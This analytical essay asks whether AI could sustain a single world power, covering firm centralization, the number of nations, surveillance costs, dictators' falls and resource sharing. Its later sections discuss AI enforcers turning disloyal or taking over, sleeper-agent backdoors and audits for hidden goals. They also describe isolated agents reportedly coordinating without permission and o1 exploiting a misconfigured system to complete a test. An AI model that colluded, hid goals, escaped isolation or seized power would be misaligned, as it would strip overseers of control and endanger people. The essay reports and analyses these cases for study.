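### What a centre could know

Dai's argument deals with conflicts of interest and mostly doesn't address Hayek's problem of local knowledge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could also solve much of that problem. It describes three kinds of knowledge that machines can gather centrally. Software can read old archives and business records. It can learn unspoken skills from recordings of experts at work or data from fleets of self-driving cars. It can also find patterns that no person could list, such as the signs of a fraudulent payment. A shopkeeper might once have known best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its sales data.

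Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Owning a café strengthens the owner's position when they divide the profits, so it gives the owner more reason to make that effort. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and let α be the share of that value that a manager could still get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

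λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get half the value alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.5, whereas any gain from coordination would be enough if she could get nothing alone. This result applies only if headquarters can acquire her knowledge. Otherwise, the café is useless to headquarters without her and, under the model, it is better to leave the café with her.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. With *N* cafés, of which it can process only *K*, the condition becomes

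λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is again one half. If headquarters can process ten of them, central ownership is guaranteed to be better when coordination multiplies the value of effort by at least about 15. If it can process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. Central ownership could also be better at lower factors.

The model's case for local ownership is that it gives managers a reason to make an effort. An AI manager with no interests of its own wouldn't need such a reason, so combining the model with Dai's argument strengthens the case for centralization. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still think separate AI agents might need some authority of their own, since nobody can write instructions for every situation.

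Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local for other reasons. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines, and machines trained on past data can fail in rare cases, including some of the most dangerous ones in medicine. A controller on Earth can't steer a Mars rover around a sudden obstacle in time. The law may require a human pilot or doctor, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would do as well. They think these exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. But they accept that knowledge can also spread outwards, because a small independent firm may be able to use expertise that a headquarters has put into software.

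Their evidence comes mainly from American retailers. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and give away samples. Walmart began linking its stores to its headquarters by satellite in 1987. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by only 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, but after decades of computers, four retailers with 40% of one country's sales are still very far from a single firm running everything.

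### Firms made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AI. A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that worked well together. Copies of Google's chief executive could replace its 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central version would keep absorbing what the copies learned, perhaps by editing its own weights. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this central version, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions.

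Such a firm would have little reason to pay another company for work its own copies could do. But Patel doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable. A firm that plans everything internally needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide. Without competitors, its plans could stop matching what customers want. He also expects a new conflict of interest between the AI managers and the human shareholders, because the managers would know far more about the firm. He is 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

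Some of his readers thought he had overlooked the cost of computing. One estimated that all the AI data centres in the United States could run AI workers numbering in the low to middle tens of millions around the clock. More chips would raise that number, but a firm would still have to decide how to spend a limited budget. Two AI workers might finish a project in half the time, but each would have only half the budget, and messages between them would use up some of it. A firm that cared more about cost than speed might prefer a single worker.

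Suppose a project has a budget of $1,000 and each pair of workers spends $1 on messages. Ten workers make 45 pairs, leaving $955 for the work. Forty workers make 780 pairs, leaving $220. If all 40 reported to one coordinator instead, they would need only 40 links, which at $1 each would leave $960. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give this saving as a reason to centralize, but the coordinator would have to understand everything the workers sent.

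Experiments suggest that today's AI systems coordinate poorly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues, which found that groups of language models often did no better than one good model working alone, and were sometimes less accurate. Another group found that a single AI searching for information outperformed several searching together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as evidence for centralization, since one strong system beat a team, and that is reasonable for a job one system can do. But the models they describe can consider at most a couple of thousand pages at once, so a giant firm would still need many copies, which may coordinate as poorly as the groups in these experiments.

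### How many states there would be

If a singleton left production to private firms, as most governments do, the difficulty of managing a firm would matter less to it than the difficulty of governing people who want different things.

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore weigh these costs in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A large country can spread the cost of its government over more taxpayers, but more of its people have to live under policies they dislike. In a simple version of the model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and each person's position represents both where they live and which policies they prefer. *N* countries of equal size divide the line, each with its government at its midpoint. Each government costs *k*, and a person at distance *x* from their government loses *gax*, where *g* is the value of the government's services to someone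 who agrees with it completely and *a* is the fraction of that value lost per unit of distance.

Since each country has length 1/*N*, its people live 1/(4*N*) from their government on average. The total cost to the world is

*kN* + *ga*/(4*N*).

Adding countries raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when *k* = *ga*/(4*N*²), so the efficient number of countries is

*N* = ½√(*ga*/*k*).

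| Change | Cost of a government (*k*) | Cost of distance (*ga*) | Efficient number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 400 | 10 |
| Cheaper administration | 0.25 | 400 | 20 |
| Much cheaper administration | 0.01 | 400 | 100 |
| More uniform preferences | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| Nearly uniform preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both cheaper and more uniform | 0.25 | 100 | 10 |

If AI only makes administration cheaper, the efficient number of countries rises, because small groups can afford their own governments. One country is better than two only if *ga* is less than 8*k*. From the starting point, the cost of distance would have to fall by a factor of 50, or by a factor of 200 if administration had also become four times cheaper.

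AI might make distance matter less by making people more alike, for instance if rulers designed their citizens' values. It might also let one government write different laws for each region, so that fewer people had to live under policies they disliked. If a country needed its own advanced AI and data centres to stay independent, *k* could also rise, even while clerks and tax collectors cost almost nothing. A fourfold rise in *k* would halve the efficient number of countries.

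But people may not choose the efficient number of countries. If everyone in a country pays the same tax, people on the border pay as much as people in the capital but get policies that suit them less. At the starting point, people on the borders would prefer about 14 countries to ten. This helps explain why Alesina and Spolaore find that democracy leads to secessions, and to too many countries unless governments redistribute money in the right way. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, generally finds the same bias toward too many countries when countries can also choose how much their governments spend. But if the costs of distance fall very heavily on a small minority at the edge, the majority can outvote that minority and keep the country too large.

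A dictator who ignored the harm to people of being far from their government would consider only the total cost of government, *kN*, which is lowest with one country. Loyal AI could therefore favour a world state more by freeing rulers from the need for public support than by making administration cheaper.

Trade has had mixed effects on the number of countries. In the 1997 model, closer economic integration leads to more countries, because a small country that can sell abroad doesn't need a large home market. Yet Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, report that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, while trade was expanding. After 1950, the number rose as trade grew. The 2022 version of the paper explains both periods by the falling cost of distance. Borders hamper trade, so countries at first do best to remove them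 by merging, but later they can keep their borders and make them cheaper to cross. If AI makes contracts and customs checks almost free, borders will become cheaper still to cross, and states will lose less by staying separate.

War has often held large countries together. *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1996) argues that countries should tend to break up when international conflict becomes less likely, because their regions have less need for a shared army. A world government would have to give its regions another reason to stay or be able to stop them from leaving.

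## Whether AI makes surveillance and enforcement cheap and reliable

To stop a region from leaving, a world government would have to notice the region's preparations and send forces that would obey orders. AI could make both surveillance and fighting cheap. But AI enforcers that joined the rebels would be worse than none, so a ruler would care about their loyalty at least as much as their price.

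### The cost of watching everyone

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme case in which a separate loyal AI, as capable as a human, watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably did at least as much computation as a human brain. Running one watcher day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year. Watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced that year. There were also only enough chips for a few million watchers.

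Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this cost to become affordable because the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. That price would have to fall 700-fold to bring the cost down to $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of world output in 2022. This would take about 37 years at the slowest of these rates and less than 12 at the fastest. Economic growth would also make the cost more affordable in the meantime.

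Listening to people costs far less. Suppose a person speaks 16,000 words a day and writes another 4,000. At 150 words a minute, the speech would last 107 minutes. Speech-to-text software cost about 0.3 cents a minute in 2025, so transcribing it would cost about 32 cents. A small language model that year could read a million tokens (fragments of words) for about 10 cents, so reading all 20,000 words, or about 27,000 tokens, would add about a quarter of a cent. The state wouldn't have to pay separately for what the person heard, because it would already be recording whoever said it.

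| Form of surveillance | Year of prices | Cost per person per day | Yearly cost for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written messages | 2025 | 0.05 cents | $1.6 billion |
| Transcribing and reading all speech and writing | 2025 | 32 cents | $940 billion |
| A full-time AI watcher with a brain's computing power | 2022 | $240 | $700 trillion |

The middle figure is a little under 1% of world output and about a third of world military spending. A government that ran its own computers would probably pay less.

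Human informers are not much more expensive than AI surveillance. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, notes that 1% of East Germans served as informants, on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. If a world government hired 1% of humanity and paid each informer the average output per person, it would spend about $1.2 trillion a year. Dictators could already afford a great many spies. But an informer hears only a few neighbours and may lie about them, whereas software could listen to everyone and would have no personal grudges.

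These figures leave out the microphones, cameras and networks needed to record people and transmit the recordings, as well as the police or robots needed to search buildings and make arrests. Many people keep a phone within earshot that could serve as a microphone, but a plotter can leave it at home.

The state would also have to monitor other people's AI. If each person used ten AI agents, and each agent exchanged a million tokens a day, reading all their messages at 10 cents per million tokens would cost $2.9 trillion a year, three times as much as listening to the people. The state's AI might also not understand what it read. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a loyal AI might miss the purpose of a more capable AI's actions, and suggest that a dominant institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

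### False alarms and missed plots

Surveillance on this scale would produce millions of false alarms. Suppose one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is plotting against the government, and the software flags 99% of plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 7,900 plotters and 8 million innocent people. Human police could not investigate so many people, but an AI as capable as a detective could examine each case for an hour at the 2022 price of $10. One round of checks would then cost $80 million. Cheap investigation may therefore matter more to a ruler than cheap monitoring.

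A serious plot usually takes many steps, which gives the state many chances to notice it. If a plot needs ten steps and the state has a 50% chance of noticing each one, the plot has about a 0.1% chance of staying secret. But with 1,000 such plots a year, there would be a 62% chance that at least one stayed secret. A singleton that wanted to last for millions of years would have to learn from the plots it caught and keep improving.

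A singleton could save money by watching only the places where people might build weapons or leave for space, and it could stop guarding against departures once it owned everything within reach. Ten full-time AI watchers at each of 100,000 laboratories, launch sites and data centres would cost $88 billion a year at 2022 prices. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that any civilization may have to pay for some of this surveillance, because weapons able to destroy the world would threaten a free society too.

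A dominant institution might need to listen to ordinary conversations only in unusual cases, such as when it relies on an inferior kind of AI with more stable goals and has to stop anyone from inventing a better one.

### Encryption

A state can collect a message without being able to read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the key, so anyone who taps the line gets gibberish. A common type of key has 128 binary digits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need more than five million years, on average, to find the right one. Each extra digit doubles the work, so people can easily keep ahead of cheaper computing by using longer keys.

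A ruler would look for a way around encryption instead of trying to break it. A phone has to decrypt a message to show it to its owner, and software on the phone could copy it then. A world government could require this software on every device and license every chip factory. It could also use AI to find security flaws in devices that people had altered. Encryption protects people best when the state doesn't control their computers, and a singleton might control nearly all of them.

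Unbreakable encryption would conceal the contents of a message, but often not who sent it, to whom and when. It also can't disguise a large data centre's electricity use or a delivery of uranium. Rebels could design a weapon on an encrypted computer, as Bostrom fears, but they would still have to build it somewhere. Encryption might therefore protect private opinions long after it had stopped protecting armed resistance. That would matter greatly to people living under a singleton, but might do little to bring it down. The ruler would also use the same cryptography to stop rebels from sending false orders to the army.

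### How dictators lose power

Mass surveillance protects a ruler mainly from the public, but regime insiders have usually been the greater danger. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) covers 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes those who died naturally in office, lost an election or handed power to an heir. Of the 303 whose manner of removal he could establish, insiders removed 205 (68%) and popular uprisings removed 32 (11%). Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, 20 were assassinated, and foreign intervention removed 16.

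A rough calculation shows how much more a ruler could gain from loyal guards than from obedient crowds. Suppose a dictator has a 6% chance each year of losing power in one of these ways, with the risk split among them as in Svolik's data.

| Dangers removed | Remaining risk per year | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 17 years |
| Uprisings and pressure to democratize | 4.8% | 21 years |
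| Insiders | 1.9% | 52 years |
| Insiders, uprisings and pressure to democratize | 0.7% | 140 years |
| All of these and foreign intervention | 0.4% | 253 years |

The calculation assumes that removing one danger leaves the others unchanged, but a dictator who no longer feared the generals might treat the public worse and provoke more uprisings. Uprisings may also have been rare because these regimes already spied on their people and shot protesters.

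The balance between the two dangers has shifted since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. Military coups accounted for almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but for less than 10% in the last decade of the data. The share who fell during revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. These are shares of all departures, including deaths and elections, so they aren't directly comparable with Svolik's percentages. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think social media contributed to the rise in revolts by making large protests easier to organize, though they note that dictators can also use it to track opponents.

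But revolts often succeed because security forces stop defending the regime. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd. When protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days soldiers had arrested him. Svolik counts this as an uprising, but an army of machines that obeyed orders might have saved the regime. An essay assigned by Saylor Academy, an online education provider, surveys 40 cases of mass protest against dictators from 1946 to 2014 and concludes that the military ultimately decides whether the regime survives. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz contrast Egypt and Tunisia, where some scholars think professional armies resisted calls for a brutal crackdown, with Syria, where security services with clan ties to the regime quickly defended it.

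Dictators have struggled to solve this problem because any force strong enough to put down a rebellion is also strong enough to start one. Svolik points out that soldiers who know they are indispensable can demand money, privileges and a say in policy. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali therefore kept his army small and poorly equipped, which made it less dangerous to him but also less useful.

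Some rulers have become too strong for their inner circle to remove. In Svolik's account, a dictator usually begins by sharing power with allies who can threaten to remove him. If he takes a little power from them at a time and they are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed, they may wait until they are too weak to resist. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached this point. Stalin ruled until he had a fatal stroke, Saddam until a foreign invasion, and Qaddafi until an uprising. AI guards could put many more rulers in the same position, and a world ruler would not face foreign invasion.

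### Evidence from recent use

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the most careful measurement so far of how AI affects unrest, compared local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition software. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

They found that police bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

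Testing whether the software worked was harder because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead used local weather, which officials can't control and which affects whether people join in when there are protests elsewhere in China. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, or by half if the police had also bought more cameras. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments buying more technology.

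The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost no reduction to about twice the reported one. Because the earlier purchases of AI, unlike the weather, were within people's control, some other difference between the areas could still explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Reducing local protests by a quarter is also much easier than stopping a general who plans a coup.

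They also found that repression improved the technology. Two years after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products (a 49% increase), including some for ordinary businesses. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. A singleton that kept paying for better surveillance could offset some of the stagnation that comes from having no rivals. But if the surveillance succeeded, there would be less unrest and so less reason to buy more.

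Language models extend surveillance from faces to almost anything people write or do online. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, 2026) that AI has made it trivial to build profiles of millions of Americans from billions of pieces of data, which used to be impractical. This is one expert's judgement about what governments could do. Nobody has measured how such profiles affect unrest as carefully as Beraja and colleagues did for facial recognition.

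The dispute behind Bader's comment shows that a government can still depend on people outside it. According to the Hoover Institution, the Pentagon expanded its contract with Anthropic to as much as $200 million in the summer of 2025 and accepted restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* says the Pentagon tried in January to replace the company's rules with permission for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that could kill without human involvement, and the Pentagon refused. The Hill reports that the company lost the contract and went to court over its designation as a national security threat.

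A technology supplier can restrain a government by refusing an order, much as a reluctant general can, but only until the government finds another supplier or learns to build the technology itself. A singleton could own every AI company and would not need to persuade any of them, but it would still have to trust the people inside them. The Windows on Theory essay warns that AI could produce a bureaucracy loyal to whoever controls the models' training or instructions. A ruler who replaced a million soldiers with AI might no longer fear the soldiers, but a few engineers could then turn the whole army against the ruler.

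### Whether AI enforcers would stay loyal

AI systems can also act against the wishes of everyone who controls them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) reported that many OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had coordinated without permission in July 2026. Nobody had designed those agents to guard a state, and a regime with more time and money might train and supervise its own more carefully. But a ruler who tried to prevent a conspiracy by keeping the police AI and the army AI apart would rely on the same kind of isolation.

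A ruler would also need to know why such a failure happened. METR, where two of the three investigators work, has called for independent inquiries into serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether copies of a model had colluded and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the underlying causes. A government that suspected all its AI systems would need investigators it could trust, and they might have to be human.

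Copied AI guards may all share the same flaw, whereas human guards differ from one another. Suppose 1% of a ruler's human soldiers become disloyal each year, each for their own reasons. The other 99% can easily arrest them. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw shared by every AI soldier makes the whole army disloyal. The average rate of disloyalty is the same, but the ruler now has a 63% chance of losing the entire army within a century. Resetting the copies or having them vote offers little protection against a flaw they all share.

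The ruler could buy two armies from different developers. If each had a 1% chance of failing each year and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.01%, or about 1% over a century. But if one failure in ten came from a flaw that both armies shared, the chance of losing both at once would be about 10% over a century. Two armies would also nearly double the chance that at least one failed, and the two might then fight a civil war.

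Different models seem to share many weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This suggests that buying from several developers would protect a ruler less than he or she might hope, although the study measured errors on test questions rather than disloyalty.

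Somebody could also plant the disloyalty deliberately, as plotters in an AI-enabled coup might. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to behave well until a particular signal appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had more encouraging results in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, where they gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

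A ruler would own the models and could give inspectors the access that the successful teams had. But those teams examined one model and knew there was something to find. A ruler's inspectors would have to check every new system, usually without finding anything, and a system much more capable than the inspectors might be better at hiding its goals. The ruler would also have to make sure the inspectors were not working for the conspirators.

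### What happens if the enforcers fail

Unreliable AI would make a singleton under human control less secure. But disloyal AI systems might take over and rule as a single power, so the world would not necessarily return to many independent powers.

Let *q* be the chance that the enforcers stay loyal over some period, and let *r* be the chance that they take over as a united power if they do not. Suppose that otherwise the singleton breaks up. The human rulers keep control with probability *q*, but the chance that the world remains under a singleton of some kind is

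*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

If *q* is 70% and *r* is 50%, the human rulers have a 70% chance of keeping power, and the chance of a singleton is 85%. If *q* falls to 40%, the human rulers' chance falls by 30 percentage points, but the chance of a singleton falls by only 15. Doubts about AI loyalty are therefore a stronger argument against a lasting human dictatorship than against a lasting singleton.

The size of *r* depends on how the enforcers fail. If they malfunction at random, they will weaken the government but be unable to form a new one. If their training makes them refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, they may act like the Romanian army in 1989 and leave people to choose the next government. The greatest danger comes from copies that share a goal of their own and can coordinate to pursue it, since they would already control the weapons and surveillance systems a new ruler would need.

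A cautious ruler might keep enough human soldiers to stop the machines if they rebelled. But soldiers who could defeat the machines could also defeat the ruler, so the ruler would again have to worry about a coup.

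## Whether a single power would reserve resources for other values

A dictator or a disloyal army of AI systems that ruled the world would not need anyone else's consent, so other people would keep only what the ruler chose to leave them. That could still be a great deal, because space contains so much that a ruler could give away a whole galaxy and lose very little. Whether it would be enough depends on what those people want.

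### Satiable and linear values

Satiable values are values that a small share of all resources can almost fully satisfy. Suppose a group wants everyone now alive, and all their descendants, to have long and happy lives in beautiful places. They would need energy and room to spread, but once they had a galaxy, a second would add very little. Linear values have no such limit. A group that wants as many happy lives as possible thinks two galaxies full of them are twice as good as one, and two billion galaxies twice as good as one billion.

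If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that fast probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies, a ruler with linear values who gave away one galaxy would lose about one four-billionth of what they wanted. The table assumes that each galaxy has 100 billion stars and uses an illustrative formula in which a satiable group with *x* stars gets *x* / (*x* + 1 million) of what it wants.

| Grant | How far it satisfies a satiable group | How far it satisfies a linear group |
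|---|---|---|
| One star | 0.0001% | practically zero |
| A million stars | 50% | practically zero |
| One galaxy | 99.999% | 0.000000025% |
| 1% of all galaxies | practically 100% | 1% |
| Half of all galaxies | practically 100% | 50% |

One galaxy nearly satisfies the satiable group but provides only a tiny fraction of what the linear group wants. The ruler could also satisfy many satiable people separately. If each of the 8 billion people alive today had these values and received 100 million stars, each would get 99% of what they wanted, and together they would use 0.2% of the total.

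Some selfish values are insatiable. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves, twice as much as 1,000. A collector might want galaxies for their own sake. Two rivals might each want larger works of art than the other has, so no amount of resources would satisfy both.

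A grant of territory also can't satisfy every modest wish. People who care about suffering wherever it occurs would gain little from their own galaxy if the ruler mistreated digital servants in all the others. They would need the ruler to change how it used its own resources, which would mean giving up whatever it gained from the mistreatment. Other people might want one particular place, such as the Earth. The Earth is a tiny part of the reachable universe, but a ruler might need its materials early on, when it had few others.

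A linear minority would do better if the ruler used the ruler's own galaxies in a way that suited them both. If the ruler wanted bliss and the minority wanted wisdom, the ruler might create beings who were very happy and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would often work between two linear views, because the most efficient way to produce what one values will probably be worth little to the other.

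### Reasons to share

A ruler would need only a slight concern for a satiable group to give it most of what it wanted. Suppose the ruler has a linear goal but also values the group's complete satisfaction at a trillionth of all the resources within reach. In the example above, the ruler would do best to give the group about 19 million stars, which would satisfy it 95%. The ruler would give nothing only if it valued the group's complete satisfaction at less than about one part in 400 trillion of those resources.

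A ruler might also doubt its own values. Suppose it is 99% confident in a linear view and gives a 1% chance to the satiable one. If it considers the best possible future on each view equally good, giving away one galaxy adds almost 1% to the expected value of the future and loses practically nothing. If it instead thinks that all the value possible on the satiable view is worth only as much as one galaxy used well by linear standards, it would refuse to give a whole galaxy but would still do best to give about 31 million stars.

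MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied moral views because they are highly uncertain which view is correct, and that fraction would be enough to achieve a nearly ideal future according to many of them. Their advice is for people who can still influence the future, and a ruler who was certain of being right would not have this reason to follow it.

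Human rulers might also become more generous as they grew richer. Most people's selfish wants are at least partly satiable, so someone with billions of galaxies might run out of ways to benefit themselves and use the rest to help others. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires, whose combined wealth is about $16 trillion, give away only about $50 billion a year. That is around 6% of what a 5% return on their wealth would earn. A ruler who was no more generous would still give away 240 million galaxies. However, philanthropists choose their own causes, so a minority that the ruler disliked might get none of those galaxies.

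Before anyone knows who will win, rivals might also agree to share. Suppose a satiable group and a linear group have equal chances of taking over the world, and the loser will get nothing. Each can expect half of what it wants. If they agree that, whoever wins, the satiable group will get one galaxy and the linear group all the others, both can expect almost everything they want. Even if the satiable group had only a 1% chance of winning, the linear group would gain by giving up one galaxy to remove that risk. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* argues that even a despot will provide for some others if it is clever, because it will have been unsure beforehand whether it would be first to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

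Two linear groups have less to gain from such an agreement. If they are equally likely to win, each loses as much on average as it gains by promising the loser one galaxy. They might still agree if war would destroy a lot or if they disliked gambling.

The agreement might also have to come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people bargaining today might settle for goods they can have enough of, but that once they were very rich, they might want each additional unit of resources as much as the last, which would be much harder to satisfy. A leader certain to win would have no need to bargain. A winner could also break its promise, unless AI systems enforced it as they might enforce a treaty.

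### Reasons to refuse

A ruler with no concern for others' values would have no reason to reserve resources for them, even if they needed only a small share. If its goals were purely linear in resources, it would count giving up even one star as a loss and keep them all. It might also fear that the recipients would use their territory to build a rival.

Some rulers would refuse because they objected to what the minority planned to do. A ruler who believed that worshipping the wrong god was a terrible evil would object even if the worshippers wanted only one galaxy out of 4 billion. Democracies could do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority might ban activities it cared little about but minorities valued highly. They also suggest that similar groups can find it harder to compromise than very different ones. Two sects that both care about worship but follow different gods may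 have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

A singleton would also face no outside pressure to adopt more widely accepted values. MacAskill and Moorhouse use two cases to show that people often adopt such values because they would suffer for dissenting. British pressure led many countries to abolish slavery. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should stop practising polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a singleton's future rulers now tolerate minorities mainly to keep allies, trading partners or voters, their tolerance might not last once they no longer need that support.

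### Who would be likely to rule

MacAskill and Caplan warn that the path to supreme power might favour ruthless people. The main historical support comes from twentieth-century dictators such as Stalin, who show that ruthless people can win and keep absolute power. They are weaker evidence of how strongly the process selects for cruelty, because there are few cases, most of these rulers never took a psychological test, and power may have made some of them worse. Many also had good reason to fear the people around them, so even a fairly ordinary person in their position might purge the inner circle. A ruler with loyal AI guards would have less reason to do so.

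The share of rulers who are psychopaths depends heavily on how strongly the path to power selects for them. If 1% of people are psychopaths and they are ten times as likely as others to win supreme power, only about 9% of rulers will be psychopaths. But selection can build up over a career. If a future ruler needs seven promotions and psychopaths are twice as likely as others to win each one, about 56% of those who reach the top will be psychopaths. These figures are hypothetical, because there has never been a world ruler to measure.

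The historical evidence also applies mainly to people who seize power. We can infer little from it about a government that rivals set up by treaty, or about an AI whose goals come from training. Ruthlessness also doesn't always lead a ruler to keep everything. A dictator might kill every general who could mount a coup and still let a harmless religious community live as it liked. A sadistic ruler would be more dangerous to minorities, because a sadist might enjoy denying them what they wanted even if granting it required no sacrifice.

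### Whether a ruling AI would spare humanity

The most detailed debate about whether a single power would leave resources for others concerns an AI that takes over without sharing human values. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers people who think such an AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the light that reaches the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune, like that of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault wouldn't necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it, and that the AI wouldn't necessarily spare the sunlight just because it could.

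People might not be able to buy the sunlight either, since the AI might gain more from using it than from anything they could offer in return. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, they would survive even if the solar system were much smaller. Eight billion human bodies use 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes much more, but still a tiny part of the Sun's output, so their survival depends on whether the AI wants them to live.

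Yudkowsky also expects an AI to want all the Sun's energy, partly because a company that built an AI content with one solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another. As an example of the persistence that training rewards, he describes a hacking test that OpenAI gave its model o1. The target computer had failed to start, so o1 found a badly secured control program and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. This shows determination to finish an assigned task, which is different from an unlimited desire for energy. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that an AI's goals may have a hundred parts, and that a little more energy will probably always help with at least one of them.

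Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An AI that was completely indifferent to people would not need to choose between the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, because it could take both. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since they had already built one superintelligence and might build another that could challenge it. Many horses lost their lives or their places when cars replaced them, and Soares thinks the remaining horses are here because some people like them. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly would be almost as hard as aligning it completely.

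Christiano replied in the comments that an AI takeover had perhaps a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that 99% was far too confident. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The largest loss from sparing people would come from delay, because rapid industrial growth could make the Earth uninhabitable, and avoiding this might slow the AI down by about a month. If the stars within reach dwindle over roughly ten billion years, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in a hundred billion of them. He thought an advanced AI could also guard against human rebellion with less than a trillionth of its resources.

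When so small a share of resources is at stake, even a very weak preference would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano observed that people willingly spend more than that on many goals, including honouring gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. He also thought an AI might spare people in the hope of a reward, either from a distant civilization that valued human survival or, if it suspected it was in a simulation, from whoever was testing its behaviour. Soares accepted that an AI might sell records of human minds to aliens, but found other arguments of this kind unconvincing.

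Yudkowsky and Christiano both assume that an AI would have complicated goals. Yudkowsky infers that some part of it would probably always want more energy, while Christiano infers that some part would probably care a little about the people who built it. Both could be right, as in the earlier example, where a linear ruler with a one-in-a-trillion concern for others kept practically everything and still left them 19 million stars.

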